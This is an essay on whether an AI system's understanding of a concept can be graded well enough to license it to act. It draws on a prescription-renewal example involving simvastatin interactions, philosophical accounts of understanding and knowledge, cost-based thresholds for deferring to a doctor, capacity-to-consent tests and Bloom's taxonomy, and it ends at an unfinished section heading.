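# Can an AI system's understanding of a concept be graded well enough to license action?

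## The question and its parts

Schools, employers and licensing boards judge whether people understand their work well enough to be allowed to do it. AI systems now do some of the same work, so somebody has to make the same judgement about them. One way would be to grade how well a system understands a concept and let it act if it scores above a pass mark. Philosophers have long argued about what understanding is, and examiners have long graded it, but both developed their ideas mostly with humans in mind.

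### A prescription renewal

An AI system that handles repeat prescriptions might receive a patient's request for another 90 days of a drug they already take. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or hands the case to a doctor. To do this safely, it has to understand, among other things, what a drug interaction is. According to Pharmaceutical Press' *What is a drug interaction?* (2024), an interaction occurs when another drug, a herbal remedy, food, drink or a chemical in the environment changes what a drug does. The drug can become toxic or stop working. Tetracycline antibiotics, for example, can stop working when they mix with milk in the gut.

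Simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, shows why this matters for renewals. Certain other drugs block CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down in the body. The level of simvastatin in the blood then rises, and muscle tissue can start to break down, sometimes with kidney failure. Medsafe's *Simvastatin Interactions and Fatal Reports* (2014), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes 14 fatal reports since 2000. The reaction killed the patient in seven of them, and simvastatin may have contributed to the death in the other seven. Most commonly, the patient had taken simvastatin for a long time and then started an antibiotic or antifungal for a sudden infection. This danger is hard for a renewal system to catch, because the simvastatin prescription hasn't changed and the patient isn't asking about the new drug.

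The company Doctronic runs a system of this kind in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, including simvastatin, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new prescription or change a treatment. Its assessment includes a "Drug Interaction Analysis" of all the medicines and supplements the patient currently takes. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions.

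### Four blanks

The claim "It understands drug interactions well enough to renew prescriptions" needs four things specified: the system, the target (the concept or subject matter it is said to understand), the act, and what evidence would meet what standard.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps most with the blanks for system and target. It treats understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T, so "Does it understand?" is always short for "Does S understand T?" The framework separates four levels at which someone can specify S.

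A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. A chatbot's replies are such continuations, usually after further training to make them more helpful. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. As Freeborn (2026) describes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds an offset, applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Researchers then test the network on unseen data. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that pass between layers as it processes a particular input. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

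The broadest level in the framework is the *base system*, a whole kind of technology, such as language models in general. A *trained system* is one product of training with its weights frozen, such as a particular release of GPT-4. An *embedded system* is a trained system plus whatever it can consult while it runs, such as the internet, a database or a person's step-by-step prompts. A *distributed system* is the models, the resources and any people involved, counted as one unit, and the understanding need not belong to any single member.

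"Do language models understand drug interactions?" is a poor question for a regulator because it treats the models as a class. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks of the same design could memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet generalised well when the labels were real. So we can't tell from a network's design alone whether it has memorised its training data or learned the regularities in it.

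The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy identified an issue at the embedded level in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), when it considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's electronic health record. A system with access to the record might find an antibiotic that the patient forgot to mention, while the same model without access depends much more on what the patient remembers. An exam that gives every candidate a full medication list would not measure this difference.

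The distributed level matters for interpreting the pilot's results. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after launch. A clean safety record from that period would therefore reflect the software and the practitioner together. The cases in which the practitioner disagreed with the software are better evidence about the software alone.

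The target must be defined just as carefully. "Drug interactions" might mean the names of the drugs that clash with simvastatin, the enzyme that explains why they clash, or the whole subject, including interactions with milk and grapefruit juice. A claim of understanding also has a scope, which is the set of questions or cases it is meant to cover and how often each occurs. Pharmaceutical Press cites a hospital study in which 7% of patients on 6 to 10 drugs had an adverse reaction, compared with 40% of patients on 16 to 20. Good results on a sample of people taking two medicines are little evidence of how well a system would do on the people most at risk.

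A regulator grants a licence to take a stated kind of action with a stated degree of supervision. Drafting a prescription renewal for a doctor to sign and sending one straight to the pharmacy require separate licences, even if the analysis behind them is identical. The standard for a licence presumably rises with the harm a mistake could do. What counts as evidence of understanding depends partly on what one thinks understanding is.

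### Abilities and internal models

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, regardless of how it arrives at its answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. By that standard, a system understands drug interactions if it reliably catches the interaction between the patient's simvastatin and the new antibiotic, handles combinations it has not seen before, and can answer questions about altered cases, such as whether the antibiotic would be as dangerous if the patient took pravastatin instead. It would not, because CYP3A4 plays no significant part in breaking pravastatin down.

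On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system represents or computes internally. The network would have to represent the enzyme, the drugs it breaks down and the drugs that block it, in a structure that matches how they affect each other. Freeborn's proposal centres on such an internal model, which must capture real regularities in the target and yield reliable predictions about it. Understanding comes in degrees on this proposal. A system that has only memorised its training data has none, and one whose compact internal model works across a wide range of conditions has a lot. Since Freeborn requires successful prediction as well as internal structure, the proposal is probably best read as a hybrid, which Chen and colleagues' framework permits.

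Each account of understanding has a problem that would carry over to any test based on it. Chen and colleagues point out that someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it, and few people would call that understanding. So the internal model has to guide what the person does, and nobody has settled which internal properties count or how to detect them reliably. An ability-based account avoids this problem but requires specifying how far an ability extends beyond the performances anyone has observed. Scores can also mislead, because when developers optimise a system for a well-known benchmark, its score becomes a worse guide to everything else.

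Either account can add a requirement about history, that the model or ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second Alex, similar in the relevant respects, would have left the system in the same internal state, but the system has never dealt with her. Anyone who thinks the system understands only the first Alex is treating history as part of understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether human understanding has such a requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a reader could come to understand a period from an inaccurate history book if dyslexia happened to turn every error into a truth. Others deny that understanding can come from that kind of luck.

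The other optional requirement is experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands grief without having felt something like it. But few people would require a pharmacist to have experienced a drug interaction, and neither optional requirement looks important for understanding that concept.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts with the help of two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observations, one distance for 1 second, another for 2 seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

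$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one assessment LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION can lose to the table because its formula leaves out air resistance.

On a model-based account, EQUATION has the deeper understanding of falling objects regardless of the scores, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in the table. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which ability matters. LOOK-UP is ahead by seven points if the ability is success on this assessment. But if it is success on new cases, which AI researchers often design benchmarks to measure, a question about 2.5 seconds is enough to put EQUATION ahead, because LOOK-UP has no entry for it. So the two accounts can agree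 about this pair.

Requiring a history of experience doesn't readily separate the two programs. If real measurements fill the table, LOOK-UP has a direct link to real objects falling through air, and Chen and colleagues are willing to consider crediting it with a narrow understanding of those objects, though not of gravity.

If a job involves only times in the table, a regulator should prefer to license LOOK-UP, because it is right more often, however shallow its understanding. LOOK-UP should not be licensed for other times, but EQUATION could be, with limits. For a 2-second fall, the formula gives 19.6 metres, which is within half a metre of the truth for a skydiver. For 10 seconds it gives 490 metres, but a skydiver whose speed levels off at around 53 metres per second will have fallen only about 340. Nothing in EQUATION's output would reveal the error, whereas LOOK-UP gives no answer for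 a missing time, so a supervisor can arrange for a person to handle those cases.

How much all this matters depends on how often new cases turn up. Suppose that every time on the assessment was in the table, that LOOK-UP fails on all other times, and that EQUATION scores 76% everywhere. If a share *q* of real cases is in the table, LOOK-UP gets 0.83*q* of them right overall. It beats EQUATION only when 0.83*q* is greater than 0.76, which means that *q* has to exceed about 92%. Once more than roughly one case in twelve is new, the program with the lower exam score does better on the job. (The skydiver suggests that a constant 76% is generous to EQUATION.)

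Lists of drug interactions work much like LOOK-UP. In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2011) revised the simvastatin label to add the antifungal posaconazole to the drugs that patients must not combine with it. A program that held only the old list would have had no entry for posaconazole. A missing entry is worse here than in the physics example, because a user is likely to read it as "no interaction". A system that represented the mechanism could have flagged the combination earlier, since posaconazole blocks the same enzyme, CYP3A4, as the antifungals already listed. But a system that reasoned from CYP3A4 alone would approve combining simvastatin with gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, which the list rules out because it raises simvastatin levels, mainly by a different route.

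### What a licensing rule has to settle

Chen and colleagues describe two scientists who agree on all the facts about LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance, or getting the answers right, is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is only evidence of an infection. One of them can therefore credit LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding while the other credits EQUATION.

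More testing won't resolve this, but a licensing board can often leave it unresolved. Both scientists would give the same answer about what LOOK-UP will do at 2.5 seconds, which is what the board needs to know. Similarly, a patient renewing simvastatin mainly wants a person or system to notice the antibiotic. The exceptions are acts where people care about history or experience for their own sake. Someone looking for a therapist or a companion, for example, may well want more than correct responses.

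The board has to predict what the system will do in cases that nobody has tested. Utah's list has more than 170 drugs, which makes over 14,000 possible pairs and over 800,000 possible sets of three. No exam can cover them all, even before adding doses, drugs from other clinics, or risk factors such as age and kidney disease. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the second International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap" because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

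When the goal is prediction, each scientist has reason to want the other's evidence. Dr Decode should care about scores on fresh cases, since they are some evidence of what is inside the system. Knowing how a system works can justify expectations about cases outside the test, so Dr Benchmark should care about internal activity. Researchers examine that activity with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in it.

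Exams for humans rely on much background knowledge about humans. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. When a law graduate gets that score, examiners can reasonably infer some relevant experience and an ability to handle unfamiliar problems, because people who score well tend to have both. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not have reflected the same ability to generalise. A board that gave both the same licence would be relying on an inference it had checked only for people.

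## How much understanding is enough for a given act

Setting a pass mark for understanding requires a scale and a reason for drawing the line at a particular point on it. Philosophers who write about understanding have worked mostly on the scale. They generally agree that understanding comes in degrees, and many also think that how much a person needs before we can truly say "she understands it" depends on the situation. The reason for drawing the line has to come from the act, and for an act like renewing a prescription, it is mainly the harm a mistake would do.

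### Distance from an ideal

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) makes the most direct attempt to connect degrees of understanding with action. Kelp thinks philosophers went wrong by looking for the minimum that counts as understanding and building up from there, because they kept setting the minimum too high. Some required a correct explanation, for example, but a person can understand something without one, as in Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy and a light mass tied together. If heavier things fell faster, the pair would have to fall faster than the heavy mass alone, because it weighs more, and also slower, because the light mass would hold the heavy one back. Someone who follows this argument understands that acceleration can't depend on mass, but has no explanation of what it does depend on.

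So Kelp starts by defining maximal understanding of a phenomenon as knowledge of it that is complete and maximally well connected. Complete knowledge covers every truth about the phenomenon and its place among other phenomena. It is well connected if the person holds each belief on the basis of the other beliefs that actually explain or support it. Kelp imagines someone who knows that a substance turned blue litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the substance was an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. But he heard each fact from a different person in a different language and has never put them together, so he understands almost nothing even though he knows the explanation. A language model could fail in a similar way if it can say, when asked, that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin and that posaconazole blocks CYP3A4, but might still miss the problem when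 a patient takes both drugs.

Degrees of understanding are then distances from the maximum. Kelp doesn't say how to measure the distance, and Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, adds only a way to rank some pairs of people. Let *B* be the set of a person's beliefs about the phenomenon, *K* the set of things they know about it that affect their understanding, and *G* the set of connections among those things. Person 1 understands the phenomenon better than person 2 if

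$$B_2 \subseteq B_1, \qquad K_2 \subset K_1, \qquad G_2 \subseteq G_1.$$

In words, person 1 has every belief, piece of knowledge and connection that person 2 has, and knows at least one more thing. This condition leaves most real pairs unranked. If one system knows a lot about enzymes and little about kidney disease, and another knows the reverse, neither system's knowledge includes all of the other's. Counting facts doesn't rank them either, as Kelp acknowledges, because understanding can be broad without being deep. A licensing board still has to decide whether each system passes.

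On Kelp's account, "She understands this phenomenon" is true in a given context if her understanding is close enough to the maximum that she would succeed, or be likely enough to succeed, at any task about the phenomenon that the context sets. She may lack some of the skills a task requires, as long as she would succeed if she had them. Teachers discussing a school exam can truly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee hiring a biology professor can't truly say it of the same child.

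This looks promising as a licensing rule because it demands only as much understanding as the act needs. A system might understand drug interactions well enough to renew a prescription but not well enough to start a new one. The clause about skills is a problem, however. Kelp included it for cases like the dyslexic student who knows the material but can't show it in the usual ways, and an imaginary being who knows everything but can't draw inferences. It may be right to say that both of them understand. But a program that knew pharmacology perfectly and couldn't read a patient's medication list would also pass, since it would succeed if it had that skill. Nobody should let that program renew prescriptions, so a board has to judge a system with the skills it actually has.

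The words "sufficiently likely" matter even more. Kelp doesn't specify how likely that is, which is reasonable in a theory of what a sentence means. But a licensing rule would use those words as its pass mark, so the rule is incomplete until somebody says whether they mean nine times in ten or 9,999 times in 10,000.

### More than one scale

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, doubts that one maximum suits every context and defines degrees of understanding directly. The method is explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described as replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. Baumberger's purpose is to make sense of what science achieves. On this definition, a person understands a subject by means of a theory, a term broad enough to include a computer model or a history book. How well they understand the subject depends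 on how well they grasp the theory (that is, can use it), how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified they are in relying on it.

Baumberger's main example is a climate scientist using a climate model. The model can simplify the processes that matter, but it has to represent them. The scientist has to be able to run it, interpret the results and have some sense of how changing parts of it would affect its behaviour. Evidence, such as a good match with past data, has to support the scientist's reliance on the model.

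The fourth condition, commitment, is that the scientist must be disposed to use the model when a question calls for it, although stronger commitment doesn't improve understanding. This condition matters a good deal for AI systems, because a system could pass an exam made up of direct questions about simvastatin and posaconazole and yet never check for their interaction when it processes a renewal.

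Baumberger describes two ways to set a threshold from these conditions. One sets a separate minimum for each condition. The other sets a minimum for commitment and a combined minimum for the other three, so that strength in one of the three can make up for weakness in another. Separate minimums look safer for prescriptions, since using a wrong list skilfully can do as much harm as using it clumsily. Trade-offs make sense in other settings. For reliable projections of regional climate, Baumberger would accept a model that is harder to grasp if it resembles the real climate more closely, whereas in many classrooms the model that students can grasp is the better choice.

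Once trade-offs are allowed, the weights can decide who wins. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, illustrates this with a theory on which understanding depends on how much a person grasps, *b*, and how firmly they grasp it, *f*. One way to combine the two is

$$\text{score} = r\,b + (1-r)\,f,$$

where *r*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of breadth. Suppose that system A has *b* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, while system B has *b* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.9. If *r* is 0.5, B wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If *r* is 0.7, A wins by 0.78 to 0.69. No further testing of A and B will reveal the right value of *r*, because it depends on what the board wants the systems for.

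Baumberger doubts that any theory could tell us in a "quasi-mechanical" way when someone's understanding is good enough. The conditions for understanding are open to interpretation, nobody has an effective procedure for measuring how well a person meets them, and their weights change with the context. A reviewer objected that the definition then gives no verdict when one person has the better grasp and another the better justification. Baumberger answers that we can use some of our intuitive comparisons to set the weights and others to check them, much as a modeller calibrates a model on half the data and tests it on the other half. That seems fair for people, whom we have been comparing all our lives. Our intuitions about AI systems are much newer, so a board would have less reason to trust them for either purpose.

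A more detailed account of the ideal doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) accept Kelp's general framework but find it too far from what scientists do. They propose five necessary conditions for ideal understanding: sufficient accuracy of representation, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement, and fit. Fit means that what a person knows about the phenomenon must connect with the rest of what they believe. Someone might explain the fall of a cannonball both by Newton's law of gravitation and by the conservation of energy. Kelp would already require them to see how the two explanations are related. Hubert and Malfatti also want the explanations to agree with the person's background beliefs, including those about other theories and how science works. In a pharmacy, the useful background might include the fact that people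 forget to mention a one-week course of antibiotics. Fit is worth looking for, but an ideal shows only the direction in which to improve, so a board can't use it to decide when a system has improved enough.

For Kelp, context changes how much understanding is enough, but the qualities measured stay the same. Morales Carbonell makes the more radical suggestion that context also determines which qualities count. For example, one setting might require only accuracy, and another both accuracy and coherence. A defender of Kelp's simpler view could list every quality and give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero, but this assumes that somebody can complete the list.

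Licensing seems to work the way Morales Carbonell describes. To block a dangerous prescription renewal, a system mostly needs to be accurate about which drug combinations are dangerous. To advise a patient who asks whether to stop simvastatin during a course of antibiotics, it also has to explain the answer in a way the patient can follow and notice if the patient misunderstands. A higher accuracy score would be little evidence that it can do either. Under the proposal, the verdict can also depend on who is assessing the system, so a system might count as understanding by the standards of the clinic that uses it but not by those of an inquest. A board can limit disputes over the verdict by writing down the task and the conditions before the system starts work.

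### What "understanding" adds to "can do the task"

If we judge a system by its success at a task, we may not need the concept of understanding. Suppose a board has specified which requests about drug interactions a system will receive, how often it will receive each kind, what counts as an error and how many errors are acceptable. A system that meets the specification can do the job. Adding that it understands drug interactions wouldn't change the board's decision, and on Kelp's account that claim would be true more or less because the system knows enough to do the job.

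The best reply is that no board can check the whole specification, and understanding supports predictions about the cases the board hasn't checked. In an example from Kelp's 2017 paper, a biologist and the founder of a sect have exactly the same beliefs about some biological phenomenon, including a theory and the data that support it. The biologist reached these beliefs through careful research. The founder made them up to suit the sect, and they match the biologist's by coincidence. The two would get the same score on any exam about what they now believe. Kelp argues that the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the founder's invented beliefs have no connection to it.

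Kelp uses the case against Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that true and coherent beliefs are enough for understanding, but the case also bears on licensing. When new evidence comes in, the biologist will examine it and the founder will presumably make up something else. A board that expects new evidence, as any drug regulator must, has a practical reason to prefer the biologist.

Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* makes a similar point by distinguishing abilities from skills. Good eyesight is an ability most people have without trying, but seeing a tumour in an X-ray is a skill a radiologist has to learn. Stuart says one sign of a well-developed skill is that it holds up when the environment changes, which a board would want to measure. Stuart also requires people to be responsible for having their skills, and argues that no current or near-future algorithm can have this kind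 of understanding. A board could agree and still license an algorithm, since patients need their prescriptions checked reliably whether or not the checker deserves credit.

The reply shows that understanding can be good evidence, but not that it should be the criterion. If the job includes unfamiliar cases, the specification should include them and estimate how common they are, and a system that fails on them can't do the job. The claim that a system understands is then a hypothesis about why it has succeeded so far. If the hypothesis is true, the board has some reason to expect further success, but only to the extent that what the system understands determines the outcome. For example, EQUATION contains the right relation between time and distance under gravity, but its predictions for a skydiver are badly wrong once air resistance becomes large.

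### Knowledge as a licence to act

Other philosophers have asked what a person needs before acting on a single belief. Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that you should treat a statement as a reason for acting only if you know it to be true. They add that knowing it is also enough when your choice depends on it, meaning that the best option if the statement is true differs from the best option if it is false.

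One of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket. You reason that you will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing and that you should therefore take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, even though you have a 99.99% chance of losing. Their explanation is that you don't know you will lose.

People often have to act without knowing. A driver at a fork in the road, with no map or phone, might think it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is on the left. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that turning left is rational. They say the driver's reason can be "the restaurant is probably on the left", provided the driver knows this, for instance because three out of five passers-by pointed that way. It shouldn't be "the restaurant is on the left". They add that if enough depends on finding the restaurant, a good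 chance of being right isn't sufficient and the driver should stop and ask for directions.

Hawthorne and Stanley have both defended the further claim that the stakes affect whether someone knows something in the first place. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, explains the view and argues against the principle its supporters use to defend it. Suppose that on a Friday you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. On this view, you may know that the bank will be open tomorrow if nothing urgent depends on it. With the same memory, you may fail to know it if you face disaster unless you get there before Monday.

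On this view, a system that knew which drugs were safe to take together when it drafted notes for a doctor might stop knowing once it could send prescriptions by itself, even if nothing inside it had changed. A certificate that the system knows drug interactions would therefore be valid only for the stakes at which it was issued. Recording how strong the evidence was would be more useful, because each employer could then compare that with what is at stake.

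Brown's main objection is that knowing something doesn't always justify acting on it. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and finds that the left kidney is diseased. In the afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't already know which kidney it is, and a nurse replies that she does, but shouldn't operate before checking. The nurse seems right, which is hard to reconcile with Hawthorne and Stanley's theory that everything a person knows has a probability of 1. Hawthorne and Stanley accept that someone who knows the coffee pot is off shouldn't go back to check it, however anxious they feel. By the same reasoning, the surgeon would have no need to check the notes.

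Defenders of the principle could reply that the surgeon doesn't know after all, because so much is at stake. Brown answers that this assumes the view about stakes that the principle was supposed to support. The defenders' reply also fails for bets with small stakes and terrible odds. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to risk £3 on it for the chance to win a tiny fraction of a penny.

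Hawthorne and Stanley also reply that acting on knowledge in such cases is appropriate but reveals a habit that would cause trouble in similar cases where the person only seems to know. Brown points out that if those cases are common enough to make the habit dangerous, they are common enough to cast doubt on whether the person knows in this case. The objection looks successful, and the surgeon is right to check the notes no matter how sure she is.

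Brown also argues that knowledge isn't always necessary for action. A woman checks the train timetable online and leaves her office to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but the old one happens to list the same train. Philosophers generally don't count a belief that is true by this kind of luck as knowledge, yet she was surely right to rely on it. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, likewise argues that people may act on things they don't know. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that the woman broke the rule but has a good excuse. The difference between permission and a good excuse matters when we judge someone afterwards, but a board decides in advance and can only ask for strong evidence.

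A norm such as "act alone in a field only if you understand it" would be too strict for single acts. A patient whose pharmacist tells them to stop simvastatin for a week can properly do so without having heard of CYP3A4. Understanding might seem to need its own norm because it differs from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowledge can come in isolated pieces, whereas understanding usually involves connections, and Baumberger argues that understanding a subject isn't a form of knowledge at all.

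The norm is more plausible when the system has standing permission to handle whatever comes in. The pharmacist won't be there to supply the right fact each time, so the system has to find it, and connected knowledge helps. Even so, the system only needs to meet the standard for action in each case or hand the case over. Understanding is one way to do this, so a separate norm for it would add little.

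### Deriving the bar from costs

The standard for a single case can be worked out from the costs. Suppose that a system can either act alone or ask a human. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *L* the loss if it acts and is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. Assume for now that the human is always right and that a correct action costs nothing. Acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the system should act alone only if

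$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a doctor's review costs $5 and an error costs $10,000, *p* has to be above 0.9995, which means the system must be wrong less than once in 2,000 such cases. If an error costs only $100, the system has to be right more than 95% of the time. If an error kills someone and we value that loss at $10 million, it has to be wrong less than once in two million cases.

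The same arithmetic explains the lottery case without relying on the concept of knowledge. You gain a cent by selling the ticket but lose $5,000 if it wins, so you should sell only if the chance that it loses is above 0.999998, and it is only 0.9999. The surgeon should check the notes because checking takes a minute and removing the wrong kidney would be a catastrophe. She can know which kidney to remove and still not be sure enough to operate without checking.

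Engineers have used a rule of this form for decades. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a pattern when the probability of the likeliest answer falls below a threshold. With the costs above, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. The rule gives the fewest errors for any given share of rejected cases if the machine's probabilities are correct. A system that reports 0.9999 for every answer will never ask for help at any threshold below that, however often it is wrong.

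If the reviewing doctor is also wrong with probability *h*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *hL*, and the bar for acting without asking falls to 1 − *c*/*L* − *h*. A doctor who errs once in 1,000 cases lowers it from 0.9995 to 0.9985. Delay also lowers the bar, because asking can harm a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for a review.

The *p* in the rule is the chance of being right in the case at hand, given what the system can find out about it. An average over many cases can mislead. For example, a system might process 10,000 renewals, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 are for patients who have just started another drug. If it makes no errors on the routine cases and four on the others, its average accuracy is 99.96%, which is above the required 99.95%. But its accuracy on the 100 other cases is only 96%, so acting alone has an expected loss of $400 for each of them,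 compared with $5 for a review.

| Policy | Expected cost for 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|
| Act alone on every request | $40,000 |
| Ask a doctor about every request | $50,000 |
| Ask only about the 100 patients with a new drug | $500 |

A board that looked only at the average would choose the first policy over the second and never consider the third. An exam with randomly drawn cases has the same weakness if the examiners report a single score.

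The third policy works only if the system can tell which patients have started a new drug. If it can't, *p* is 0.9996 for every request. Understanding could help here even if it never improved an answer, because a system that understood why new drugs are dangerous would have a reason to ask about them, and could then send the right 100 cases to the doctor.

### Capacity to consent

Medicine already grades understanding to decide who may act. Before a patient accepts or refuses a treatment, clinicians may need to judge whether the patient has the capacity to make that decision. If not, someone else decides. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020) notes that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults have capacity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever doubts it.

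The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment is a widely used test. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) explains that clinicians use it to examine whether patients can understand the relevant information about their condition and the recommended treatment, appreciate their own situation and the consequences of their choices, reason about risks and benefits, and express a choice.

Understanding is therefore only one part of the test. A patient might correctly explain what gangrene does but deny that it has anything to do with their own blackened toes. That patient understands the information but doesn't appreciate that it applies to them. Similarly, an AI system might recite the rule about simvastatin but fail to apply it to a particular patient. This suggests that a licensing exam should score understanding and appreciation separately.

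Somebody still has to decide what the tool's scores mean. *Treatment Decision-Making Capacity in Forensic vs Non-forensic Psychiatric Patients* reports on 299 psychiatric patients in five European countries. The researchers counted patients as having high capacity if they scored at least 75% of the maximum for understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and had a score of 2 for expressing a choice. By this standard, 34.4% of the forensic patients and 41.7% of the others had high capacity. A different cut-off would change these figures, and a single cut-off applies the same standard whether the patient is deciding about a vitamin tablet or an amputation.

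Many ethicists think that a riskier decision demands more capacity. James Drane, and then Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, defended this view in the 1980s, and it became known as a sliding scale. A patient who agrees to a safe and effective treatment needs relatively little capacity, while a patient who refuses a treatment that would save their life needs much more. Someone might therefore have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

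Critics such as Mark Wicclair find this asymmetry hard to believe, since both choices seem to require the same information and reasoning. A decision can be risky without being difficult, since it can be very easy to understand that a person will die without an operation. They also worry about paternalism, because a doctor who disagrees with a refusal could raise the standard until the patient fails.

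Part of the dispute over the sliding scale is whether higher risk means that the patient needs more ability, or that the patient needs the same ability but the clinician must be surer they have it. The second version is easier to defend. A clinician can leave a vulnerable person unprotected or take away a capable person's power to direct their own life, and Hawkins and Charland describe both mistakes as moral failures. When one mistake would be much worse than the other, it makes sense to demand more evidence before risking it. The evidence required may still differ between accepting and refusing treatment, but this doesn't imply that refusing takes more ability.

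The sliding scale is much less controversial for an AI system. Wrongly rejecting a system doesn't deprive it of a right to run its own life, although patients may lose a cheaper or faster service. There is also no presumption of competence to overcome, so the developer can reasonably bear the burden of proof. The asymmetry makes sense too, because in the example above an unnecessary referral to a doctor costs $5 and approving a dangerous renewal costs $10,000. A system can therefore be fit to refer cases to a doctor on evidence far too weak to justify letting it approve renewals.

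## Scales that rank understanding by depth

Teachers have long set exams for "deep" understanding, and some have written depth scales, which are ordered lists of levels from shallow to deep. A licensing board might hope to use one of these scales to compare the level a renewal system has reached with the level that renewals require. This works only if the levels really come in order, and the evidence for that is weaker than the popularity of the scales suggests.

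### Bloom's taxonomy

The best-known scale, Bloom's taxonomy, began as a way to save examiners work. Krathwohl (2002) recounts in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that Benjamin Bloom, of the University of Chicago's Board of Examinations, wanted universities to share test questions, which required a common way to describe what each question measured. His group published the taxonomy in 1956 with six levels and assumed that a student had to master each one before the next. Krathwohl belonged to that group and also worked on the 2001 revision, which changed the level names to verbs and swapped the top two levels.

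| 2001 level | 1956 name | A task about drug interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Name an antifungal that patients must not combine with simvastatin |
| Understand | Comprehension | Explain why the combination is dangerous |
| Apply | Application | Run a standard interaction check on a patient's medication list |
| Analyse | Analysis | Work out which of nine medicines could be behind a patient's muscle pain |
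| Evaluate | Evaluation (then sixth) | Judge whether a clinic's rule for handling interactions is safe |
| Create | Synthesis (then fifth) | Design a monitoring plan for a patient who has to take two drugs that interact |

"Understand" is only the second level here. Bloom's group had considered the word but dropped it, because teachers who want students to "really" understand something can mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. A developer who claims that a system understands drug interactions could mean the second level or the fifth.

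The revision also loosened the order. Explaining belongs to Understand and executing a procedure belongs to Apply, but Krathwohl accepts that explaining can be the more complex of the two. A pharmacy assistant might run the standard check perfectly without knowing why it works. Krathwohl still claims only that the centres of the six levels would probably run from simple to complex. That is enough for planning a course, but a board can't infer from it that a system which passes at Apply would also pass at Understand.

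The 2001 version adds a second dimension, the kind of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). Combining these four kinds with the six levels gives a grid of 24 cells, and a system could reach different levels for different kinds of knowledge. Metacognitive knowledge matters a lot for renewals, because a system that can identify where its own checks are weak has a reason to send those cases to a doctor.

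### Grading answers with SOLO

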